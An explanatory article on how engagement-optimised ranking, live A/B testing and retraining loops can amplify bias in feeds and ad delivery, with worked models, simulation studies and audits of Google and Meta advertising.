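# Engagement optimisation and feedback loops that amplify bias in deployed AI systems

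## What engagement optimisation is and how live systems are changed by experiment

Engagement optimisation is the practice of training, ranking or selecting versions of a digital system to raise engagement metrics. These metrics measure what users do, such as how often they click, how long they watch, and whether they reply, return the next day or press a thumbs-up button. Social networks, video sites and advertising systems have worked this way for years, and chatbot companies collect comparable signals. The practice can amplify bias because the system learns from behaviour it helped to produce. If hostile, lopsided or flattering material draws more reactions, a system tuned to reactions can enter a feedback loop in which it shows more of that material, gathers more reactions to it, and passes those reactions on as data for the next version.

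### Why companies count clicks

In *Ranking by Engagement*, a note for an association of technology workers called the Integrity Institute, Cunningham (2023) argues that the leaders of social media companies care most about retention, or whether people keep coming back, which is usually counted as daily active users. They would give up a good deal of engagement for more retention. Companies give teams engagement targets mainly because engagement can be measured more easily in a short time. Engagement measures such as clicks are therefore proxy metrics, easily measured quantities that stand in for the goal.

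The proxy has decent experimental support. Several platforms have kept a group of users for months or years on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. According to Cunningham, engagement-ranked feeds increase daily active users by a single-digit percentage and time spent by a double-digit percentage compared with chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to nearly chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, includes the same figures and adds that Twitter users on a long-running chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day.

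These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement. The ranked feeds and most of the chronological ones had quality filters and many other adjustments, and the experiments measured effects only on readers, not on the people who write the posts. A company's existing feed also does not always maximise engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment that re-ordered feeds to reduce polarisation, users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X (formerly Twitter). *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but would raise engagement in about a third of the months.

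Cunningham also observes that the content with the highest predicted engagement is often low in quality, such as clickbait, spam, scams and misleading headlines. Engagement measures immediate appeal, so a click on a false headline counts the same as a click on a true one. Low-quality content tends to drive users away eventually, so companies add quality terms to their rankings out of self-interest. Sensitive content, Cunningham's term for material such as abuse, hate speech, nudity and hyper-partisan politics, is a harder case. It is also often engaging, but reducing it often lowers retention, and users in surveys frequently rate it more favourably than the company had hoped. Companies still want less of it, partly on principle and partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators object. They tend to reduce it indirectly, because they are also wary of appearing to judge content.

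The claim about retention is the weakest of these, since Cunningham's summary table puts the correlation between sensitivity and retention at zero. Even if the correlation is zero, a company that tracks only retention would get no warning of a rise in abuse. The evidence on quality also needs care. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 found higher predicted engagement for low-quality posts, but Cunningham points out that a ranking that penalises low quality could create this pattern by itself among the posts users see, because a low-quality post would then reach a feed only if its predicted engagement was high.

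A formula in the same note shows why a company that cared only about retention would still include quality in its ranking. If all the measures are on a common scale, the weight on quality that best predicts retention is (ρ_q − γρₑ) / (1 − γ²), where ρₑ is the covariance of engagement with retention, ρ_q that of quality with retention, and γ that of engagement with quality. With invented values of ρₑ = 0.3, ρ_q = 0.1 and γ = −0.3, the weight is about 0.21, roughly twice the 0.1 it would be if quality were unrelated to engagement. The more negative the covariance between engagement and quality, the more retention the company loses by ranking on engagement alone.

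### The ranking score

Large feeds turn engagement metrics into an order by means of a ranking model, which predicts how a user will react to each item. Cunningham notes that the best predictors are usually plain history: how often this user engaged with similar items, and how often other users engaged with this one. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed gives the basic score for a post as

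**Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))**

where P(action) is the probability that this particular user will take a given action on the post, and the sum runs over all the actions in the model. In May 2026 the documentation listed fifteen of them, among them liking, replying, sharing and lingering. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.

X released the weights themselves in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one outsider's reading of the released code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The comparison of two posts below uses those three weights and invented probabilities.

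| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.077 |
| Political taunt | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.020 + 0.200 − 0.117 = 0.103 |

The taunt ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If its chance of being reported doubled to one in a thousand, its score would drop to −0.014, well below the photograph's. The weights multiply predictions about one user, not counts of what others have done, so the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that their probability can affect the ranking only if it has a large weight.

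X then adjusts this sum, multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow and marking down repeated posts by one author. The weights also change. Mick, who reads each release of the code, recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, with three other values in between. By then, a like had a weight of 0.708. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to choose the weights that maximise retention, because a proper answer would require a great many large, long experiments. In practice, companies try a change and observe the results.

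### From an idea to a new baseline

Suppose an engineer thinks replies deserve more weight. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes what happens to such an idea at DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. The engineer writes the change and runs an offline test, which scores the new version against stored records of what users did. Offline tests are meant to weed out weak ideas without a live experiment, which can need millions of users to detect a small effect, takes weeks and may worsen the service for the people in it (*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, 2025). However, the stored records contain reactions only to what the old version showed.

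A candidate that survives goes to an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of the live system and compares the metrics. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the change. Specialists generally regard this as the most realistic kind of evaluation, according to the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), but academics mostly cannot run one, which is why so much public knowledge of these systems comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees. A platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

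The next step is to decide whether to give the tested version to everybody. At NetEase, a meeting called Launch Review considers the offline and live results together with guardrail metrics, which measure things a new version must not worsen, whatever it gains elsewhere. A version that breaches a guardrail is not launched. *AgentX* (2026) describes a looser rule in an automated testing system at the video company Kuaishou. Severe damage to a guardrail metric blocks a change, but moderate damage sends it to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. Under both rules, a guardrail protects only what somebody decided to measure, so reviewers cannot block a launch over a rise in hostility if nobody has measured it.

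After the launch, the new version becomes the baseline for the next test. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a job-search system, calls this baseline the "majority member experience", and its engineers keep checking it for problems that do not at first lower engagement. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can build up as each winner becomes the next baseline. When many candidates are compared using noisy measurements, the winner's score is often partly due to luck. In their system, once software accepts a lucky offline result as the new reference, later candidates start from a version that may be no better than the old one, even though the log shows only improvements.

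Two-week tests are usually reliable, at least about the direction of an effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. The known exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a company judging by the first month would have launched the worse version.

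### Two cycles

Two cycles change a system of this kind at the same time. In the retraining cycle, the ranking model learns from fresh user data, usually on a schedule and without a separate decision about each update. In the selection cycle, the company compares versions of the system and keeps those with better metrics. People have traditionally proposed these versions, but *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that AI agents now design some of them at YouTube.

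*The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people saw versions of Reddit's popular feed with the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40 percent but did not change what people thought of the post. Unless engineers correct for this effect, the predictions of a model retrained on such clicks will attribute the advantage of a high position to the post itself. How much this bias grows over many rounds of retraining depends on the strength of the feedback loop. On X, a user's behaviour feeds back even without retraining, because the model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares as an input.

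The selection cycle depends on staff incentives. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Shiffman observes that where staff are rewarded for raising engagement, anyone who makes a change that lowers it must then keep colleagues from accidentally undoing it. The selection and retraining cycles can each continue without the other. A model that keeps retraining can drift even when launches are frozen, and a series of launches that each favour replies a little more can fill a feed with quarrels even if the model is never retrained. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that short tests may pose the same problem for chatbots, where the tests evaluate changes to the language model or to its system prompt, the standing instructions it works from.

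The claim that a company "maximises engagement" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company-wide goal, a team's goal over six to twelve months, the metrics that inform a launch after a week or two, and the weights inside the ranking score. Executives can truthfully deny that engagement is the company-wide goal even when the company decides most launches on engagement metrics.

### Biased content, baselines and fault

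Content is biased when its mix departs systematically from a stated baseline, and a system amplifies a kind of content when it shows that kind more often than the baseline would. The phrase "biased content" covers four different things, and none of them can be identified from a feed alone.

Bias by group means that a system shows something to one group more than to another, as when a job advertisement reaches mostly men. The audience has to be compared with the people who could have seen the advertisement, because an audience that is 80 percent male proves little if 80 percent of the eligible users online that day were men. Political slant is an excess of posts from one side. Someone who follows mostly conservatives will see mostly conservative posts in any feed, so the natural baseline is a chronological feed from the same accounts. Hostility covers insults, outrage and attacks on opponents.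 The amount in a feed can be compared with the amount in a chronological feed or with what users say they want, and the two comparisons may give different results. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that the ranking on X wrongly treats outrage as interest, which makes sense only if interest means something other than engagement. Agreement with the user is mainly a concern with chatbots. A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so the baseline must be the correct answer, or the answer to the same question from someone who gave no opinion.

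The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. Compared with that feed, the ranked feeds reduced the share of such posts, though this may be due to their quality terms rather than to predicted engagement. A different mix of content also does not necessarily change users' opinions. The same workshop concluded that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. It added that experiments on individual users would miss any effect that works through publishers or society.

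Fault, moral responsibility and liability are also different things. A fault is a behaviour that the system should not have, whoever caused it. If the heavier weight on replies fills feeds with abuse, that is a fault even if everyone involved took care. Moral responsibility belongs to people, and on most accounts it requires that they could foresee the behaviour and had enough control to prevent it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet those conditions. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without moral blame. At NetEase, AI agents write much of the code for new versions, but engineers choose which versions enter a live test and people approve the full launch. So somebody always makes the decision, and whether that person could have foreseen the fault depends a good deal on what the test measured.

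## How a feedback loop turns a small skew into a large one

A feedback loop can turn a slight difference in click rates into a very lopsided feed, because each round starts from where the last one ended. The three small models below show this happening through retraining, luck, and a company's choice between versions. Their numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real platform.

### Retraining on clicks

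Suppose a feed holds two kinds of post, hostile and calm, and begins by showing equal numbers of each. Users click on 12 percent of the hostile posts they see and 10 percent of the calm ones. After each round the system retrains, and each kind of post gets the same share of the next feed as it had of the last round's clicks. If hostile posts have a share s of the feed, their next share is

**s′ = 0.12s / (0.12s + 0.10(1 − s))**

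The odds (the ratio of hostile to calm posts) start at 1. Each round multiplies them by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, so after n rounds they are 1.2ⁿ.

| Round | Hostile share if all exposure follows clicks | Overall click rate in that case | Hostile share if a fifth of exposure is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 11.4% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 11.7% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 11.9% | 66% |

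Over twenty rounds, the company's click rate rises by only about one click per hundred posts, while calm posts nearly disappear. Between the first two rounds, the click rate goes from 11.0 to 11.1 percent and the share of hostile posts from 50 to 54.5 percent. Someone who compared only those rounds might reasonably call both changes small.

In the last column, the system splits 20 percent of the feed evenly and allocates the rest by clicks. The hostile share settles near 66 percent, where clicks raise it as much as the even split lowers it. This share is the positive solution of s² + 0.1s − 0.5 = 0.

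The model assumes that the two click rates never change, that there are always enough posts of both kinds, and that the system counts clicks without dividing them by the number of times it showed each post. The last assumption matters most, because a system that did divide would correctly estimate the rates as 12 and 10 percent in every round. If it then shared out exposure in proportion to those rates, the hostile share would stay at 54.5 percent. But a system that always put the highest predicted rate first would fill the feed with hostile posts at once, without any feedback loop, so a lopsided feed does not by itself prove that a loop produced it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, make the general point that perfect prediction does not produce a fair spread of attention, because small differences in score near the top of a list become large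 differences in visibility.

### Early luck

Two equally appealing posts can also end up with very unequal audiences. The standard model of this is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In a feed, the balls stand for clicks and the colours for posts. Each new user sees one of the two posts, with a probability equal to that post's share of clicks so far, and clicks on it.

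Whichever post gets the first click then has two balls out of three, and so a 67 percent chance of getting the next one. Each new click changes the shares less than the one before, so they gradually settle. Every final split between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, which means there is a 50 percent chance that one post ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks, and a 20 percent chance that one ends up with more than nine-tenths. If each post starts with ten clicks instead of one, the chance of a split beyond three-quarters falls to about 2 percent. A platform can therefore remove much of the luck by showing every new post a fair number of times before using clicks to decide what to show.

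Over thousands of separate posts, this kind of luck helps calm posts as often as hostile ones, so it concentrates attention without shifting the feed towards either type. But if the system learns about categories, a few lucky hostile posts may raise its predictions for all hostile posts and so shift the feed towards them. Click counts alone don't distinguish a lucky post from a better one.

### Choosing between versions

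The selection cycle can also add bias. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its feed in each round and launches the one with the highest measured engagement. Suppose also that, across the versions, measured engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with a bias such as the share of hostile posts. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's bias is on average 0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46 standard deviations above the mean, even though the company selected only for engagement.

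If each round's ten versions are variations on the previous round's winner, the increases in bias add up to about 4.6 standard deviations after ten rounds. The standard deviation here measures how much bias varies among the versions in one round, which may be small. If it is half a percentage point in the share of hostile posts, ten rounds add about 2.3 percentage points.

Reviewers who looked at launches one at a time would probably miss the trend. In about a third of the rounds, the winner is less biased than the version it replaces. After ten rounds, however, there is about a 93 percent chance that the feed is more biased than when it started. Testing more versions speeds up the drift, though less than proportionally. Choosing the best of a hundred versions adds about 0.75 standard deviations of bias a round.

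These figures assume that engagement and bias follow a joint normal distribution, that the correlation stays at 0.3, and that new versions scatter evenly around the last winner. They also assume that nobody measures the bias. A guardrail metric for hostility would help, but if it allows a slight worsening against the current baseline, it will allow another in the next round, because the worse version is now the baseline. A stricter guardrail would compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the feed of two years ago.

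### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction, introduced by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, is a general framework for systems that alter the outcomes they forecast. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) explains its central idea, performative stability. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes its own predictions helped to produce gives back the same model.

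Suppose 10 percent of users would click on a post without any promotion. A higher predicted click rate moves the post to a better position, and each predicted percentage point adds half a point to the actual rate. If the model first predicts 10 percent, the actual rate is 15 percent. After retraining, it predicts 15 percent and the actual rate rises to 17.5. With further retraining, both approach 20 percent, where they agree. An accuracy test at that point would show no error, yet the post gets twice the clicks it would have had without promotion. If each predicted point added a full point or more, the predictions would keep rising until they hit some outside limit. Good accuracy on fresh data is therefore weak evidence that a system has not shaped its users' behaviour.

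Pagan and colleagues treat performative prediction as an umbrella term for loops with quite different consequences. A recommender, for example, may change what people want or only what they click on. They traced the steps by which a system reaches a decision and distinguished five types of loop, according to which step the decision feeds back into. They checked this scheme against 24 published papers and simulated each type with a recommender that decides whether to show a single item to 1,000 users in two groups. In most runs, group 1 was initially more interested in the item than group 2.

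| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | People's real interests or traits | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Interests moved towards two extremes |
| Feature | The recorded data about a person | Recorded viewing time depends on what the system offered | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
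| Model | The data used for retraining | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Predictions settled about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

The sampling result depends on a rule much like the urn's. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer came from group 1 or group 2 with a probability equal to that group's current share. The two groups were almost equal in number at the start, so the loop created a shortage of group 2 users out of a difference in interest. Feedback can also correct a bias. The feature loop did so because each round brought in accurate new information about people whose interest the system had underestimated.

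In these terms, the click-counting example above is a model loop, since the system's own choices determine the data it learns from. The choice between versions is harder to place, because Pagan and colleagues treat the whole development of a model as a single block, and a launch decision happens inside that block. Their scheme covers a system's effects on its data and users more fully than it covers a company's changes to the system.

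### What simulations have found

Much of the research on these loops uses simulated users, because a simulation can cover years of simulated time. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained in each of 90 rounds. They measured overlap by pairing each of 100 simulated users with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the baseline was the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew every user's tastes.

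When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above this baseline and then fell back. With repeated retraining it kept rising for every method except random recommendation, and users got no matching benefit from their choices. The users who benefited least generally behaved most like their neighbour. Tastes were fixed in this simulation, so users came to act more alike without their tastes becoming more similar. The result is tilted somewhat by the assumption that users already knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it, so recommendations could add little information.

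Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied popularity bias, the tendency to recommend a few popular items and ignore most of the rest. They found that the feedback loop increased this bias and generally affected users from the minority group more strongly. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation of such a loop over 20 rounds on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. Of three algorithms, a personalised method that learns to rank items for each user showed the steepest rise in the popularity of the items it recommended. According to the same work, the majority's preferences can come to dominate the minority's until the differences between the groups fade.

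Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) complicate this account in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a more recent simulation based on real records of 1,021 people's purchases on Amazon and 366 people's listening on the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly, and varied how often users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. They measured diversity by how evenly people spread their consumption over items.

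At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who more often followed recommendations had clearly more varied consumption, while on Amazon the effect was mild and depended on the recommender. Within each run, however, individual users' consumption became less varied month after month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory, and that studies that measure diversity only at the end of a period miss the narrowing.

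Their own results allow a milder reading. Diversity fell at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero, where the recommender cannot be the cause. A likelier cause is the rule for users' independent choices, which drew 40 percent of the options from each person's own most frequent items and another 40 percent from the most popular items overall. Consumption became less diverse than it was at the start, but recommendations often left it more diverse than the same users' consumption would have been without them, which is the more relevant comparison.

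The evidence that people converged on the same items is stronger, at least for shopping. On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as people used recommendations more. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration: it is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. With one algorithm, it was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Three algorithms more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap between users rose by at most 15 percent. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time and approached a limit.

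### What slows a loop down

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing items other than those the system predicts will do best. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) model this as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε of what people see depends on the system's current estimates and a share ε is an unbiased sample of everything available. The even split in the retraining model works in a similar way, with ε = 0.2. Nasraoui and Shafto also explain that a system without exploration can learn that it has overrated an item, because it shows the item and users ignore it, but it never shows an item it underrates and so gets no evidence of the mistake. They call the items that people are very unlikely to see a blind spot.

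Exploration works well against bad luck and blind spots because in both cases the system's estimates are wrong. It does much less if users really do click more on hostile posts, since better data will only confirm it. In the retraining model, the even split helps by reserving space for calm posts, and the information it gathers makes no difference.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) found that a little exploration can make a user's interests drift faster. In the paper's simulation, a recommender showed a user five items at a time out of 100, and each click or failure to click changed the user's interest in that item. The system was called degenerate if interests moved without limit away from where they started. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests produced faster drift than two standard learning algorithms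 that explore, and random recommendation produced the slowest. Adding a small amount of random noise to the perfect recommender's rankings sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find the items whose appeal grew fastest, but larger amounts slowed the drift down.

Adding new content limited the drift more reliably in this simulation. When the stock of items grew steadily, the drift stopped under both learning algorithms because they no longer had to keep showing the same items. It continued under the recommender with perfect knowledge, which kept showing its top-ranked items. A news feed has a constant supply of new posts, but this helps only if the posts differ in the relevant way. If a user's appetite for insults is growing, for example, more posts containing insults don't count as new items.

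Satiation can also stop a loop. Jiang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which interest changes by the rule μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b each time the user sees an item. If k is positive, interest normally grows without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system shows the item. In the retraining model, suppose people tire of hostile posts, and the click rate on them falls steadily from 12 percent when they fill half the feed to 9 percent when they fill all of it. The rate matches the 10 percent for calm posts when the hostile share reaches 83 percent, so the share stops there, still far from an even split.

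A short test can miss part of a feedback loop's effect. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a model of boredom in which a user's attention halves each round and good videos replenish it. Watch time equals attention multiplied by video quality. With quality at 1, watch time holds steady at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, watch time falls immediately to 1, then gradually to 0.5 as attention declines. A test that ended after one round would show watch time falling by half, but it eventually falls by three-quarters.

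Explicit negative feedback, such as a report or a press on "not interested", can reverse a loop if it carries enough weight. Suppose users report one hostile post in 1,000 and one calm post in 10,000, and the system gives a post one point for each click and subtracts w points for each report. A hostile post then earns 0.12 − 0.001w per showing and a calm one 0.10 − 0.0001w. These are equal when w is about 22. The hostile share still grows if w is smaller, but more slowly, and shrinks if w is larger. This works only if unhappy users stay and report posts. If they leave instead, as in the sampling loop, their reports stop and the remaining data make hostile posts look more popular than before.

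### How far to trust simulations for live systems

Simulations are good at showing that a mechanism can work and which conditions it needs. They are much weaker evidence of how large its effect is on a real platform, because that depends on rules the researchers chose. In *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025) call their model conceptual until they can calibrate it on a retailer's logs. They also assume that any measure against bias improves the quality of recommendations, so their conclusion that such measures work to some extent adds little evidence.

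Some omissions probably make simulated loops too weak. Dean and colleagues note that most simulators treat the available content as fixed and ignore how a recommender affects the people who make it. On a real platform, creators can see what gets promoted and produce more of it. That would raise the hostile share of posts even if users' habits stayed the same. Other omissions probably make the loops too strong. Simulated users seldom get material from friends, search engines or other apps outside the loop, and most simulations leave out the quality terms and penalties that platforms add.

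The simulations also mostly measure how popular the recommended items are and how similar users become, usually for films, songs or shopping, rather than hostility or political slant. A finding that shoppers converge on the same brand of coffee does not establish that a social feed will show angrier posts. Establishing that requires evidence that anger raises engagement on the platform, as well as measurements of what its feed shows.

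Remedies have been tested even less than the loops themselves. For *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) searched for studies that tested bias-reduction methods over repeated rounds, either in a simulation or on live users. Of the 347 papers they screened, 24 qualified. More than half of those measured only performance, such as click rates, and only about a quarter measured both performance and fairness. Most had at least one author from industry, and the results reported from live tests were mostly about performance. A method that passes a single-round test may still fail later. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a one-time correction leaves the loop running, so the disparity can return, and they recommend setting fairness goals over a longer period.

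A/B tests on live systems use real people instead of simulated users, but they can also miss a feedback loop. With monthly retraining, a three-month test covers about three rounds. In the retraining model, the hostile share would have reached 63 percent by then and would later rise to 97 percent. If both groups in the test supply clicks to the same ranking model, each group's behaviour also changes how the model ranks the other group's feed, so the difference between the groups shrinks even as both feeds drift. To measure the loop, a company would have to give each group its own model, trained only on that group's data, and keep the models separate for many rounds.

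## Online advertisements delivered by predicted clicks

In 2012, a Google search for a person's name often produced an advertisement for public records about that person. Some of these advertisements were neutral, while others suggested that the person had been arrested. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, found one of the latter beside her own name, although the advertiser had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she tested whether advertisements suggesting an arrest appeared more often beside names associated with Black people.

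### Arrest records and first names

Sweeney took 63 first names that American parents give mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, nearly all from earlier studies of birth records. She collected the full names of 2,184 real people with those first names and searched for each one on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search. Instant Checkmate placed more of the advertisements than any other company.

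| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name for which 81 percent of the company's advertisements on Reuters used arrest wording. The wording also did not reliably indicate whether a person had an arrest record. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral advertisements, although the company's database had arrest records under all three names.

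Sweeney's possible explanation is how Google chose between ad texts. An advertiser could supply several versions for the same search. Google's software showed them equally often at first, then gave more weight to the versions that drew more clicks. If people searching for a Black-identifying name clicked on "Arrested?" slightly more often than people searching for a white-identifying one, the software would show that text more often for Black-identifying names, and the difference would grow as in the retraining model above. This would happen even if the company had supplied identical texts for both groups of names and nobody had intended the result. Google earned money from each click, so the weighting also served its financial interest.

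Sweeney did not have the click data needed to test this. She also considered whether Instant Checkmate had supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names, but the company's founders told her that they gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If that is true, clicks are a likelier cause of the difference in wording. However, clicks do not easily explain why, on Google.com, the company had 366 advertisements for 835 Black-identifying names and only 66 for 1,349 white-identifying ones. Weighting between texts affects which of the company's advertisements appears for a name, not whether one appears at all. This second gap may depend on which names the company bid for.

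### How Meta's auction narrows an audience

Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives predicted clicks a more direct role. An advertiser supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience and a budget, and picks an objective such as views, clicks or sales. Meta then decides which members of the audience see the advertisement. Each time there is a space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

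**Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget, and does not tell the advertiser what it bid for each person.

The auction can skew an audience in two ways. The example below leaves out the quality score and uses invented numbers for a job advertisement with a bid of $1 per click.

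| What differs between men and women | User | Job ad's value | Best rival's value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | Man | $1 × 2% = 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | Job ad |
| Predicted clicks | Woman | $1 × 1% = 1.0 cent | 1.5 cents | Rival |
| Price of reaching them | Man | $1 × 1.5% = 1.5 cents | 1.0 cent | Job ad |
| Price of reaching them | Woman | $1 × 1.5% = 1.5 cents | 2.0 cents | Rival |

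In both cases only men see the job, although the employer asked for everyone. Competing advertisers vary from one auction to the next, so real audiences are seldom this one-sided. The right remedy still depends on the cause. If Meta dropped predicted clicks from the formula, women would see the job in the first case but not in the second.

### What the audits measured

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements to measure these effects. To test the effect of content, they ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. The advertisements therefore faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's system treated their content.

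Facebook reported the gender of an advertisement's audience but not its race, so the researchers uploaded lists of voters from North Carolina, where public records state each voter's race. They took white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's regional reports to estimate the racial makeup of each advertisement's audience. About 10 percent of delivery fell outside the chosen regions. After publication, the researchers labelled the racial shares as estimates at Facebook's request.

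The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 percent male and more than 70 percent white, while those for janitor jobs reached an audience that was more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, an advertisement for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and one for taxi drivers an audience that was 75 percent Black. The audiences for housing advertisements showed little skew by gender, but their Black share ranged from 51 percent to more than 72 percent.

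These figures describe the researchers' own advertisements, and real employers' results may differ. Ali and colleagues do not consider every skew wrong. Few people would object if an advertisement for cosmetics reached mostly women, but US law protects access to jobs and housing.

In further tests, advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics went to very different audiences from the start, before users had much chance to react. The researchers also made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still process the image. Among all US users, the hidden pictures with stereotypically male themes reached an audience that was about 60 percent male, compared with about 45 percent for those with stereotypically female themes. Users could not see the pictures, so their reactions to these advertisements could not have caused the gap. Facebook's software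 was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

The model presumably learned to predict clicks from people's responses to earlier advertisements, so the skew would come from past clicks. The experiments are strong evidence that predicted engagement can skew delivery. They are much weaker evidence that a feedback loop makes the skew grow, because they did not follow the model through repeated retraining.

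### When the price of reaching women matters more

An earlier experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, summarised by Ali and colleagues, suggests that skewed delivery sometimes has a cause other than predicted clicks. Advertisements for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics went to more men than women, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women cost more to reach. If so, competition from other advertisers outweighed women's higher click rate.

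Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent male at the highest. Because the content stayed the same, differences in predicted interest between advertisements could not explain the change. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach proportionally fewer women without intending to, even on a platform that makes no predictions about interest.

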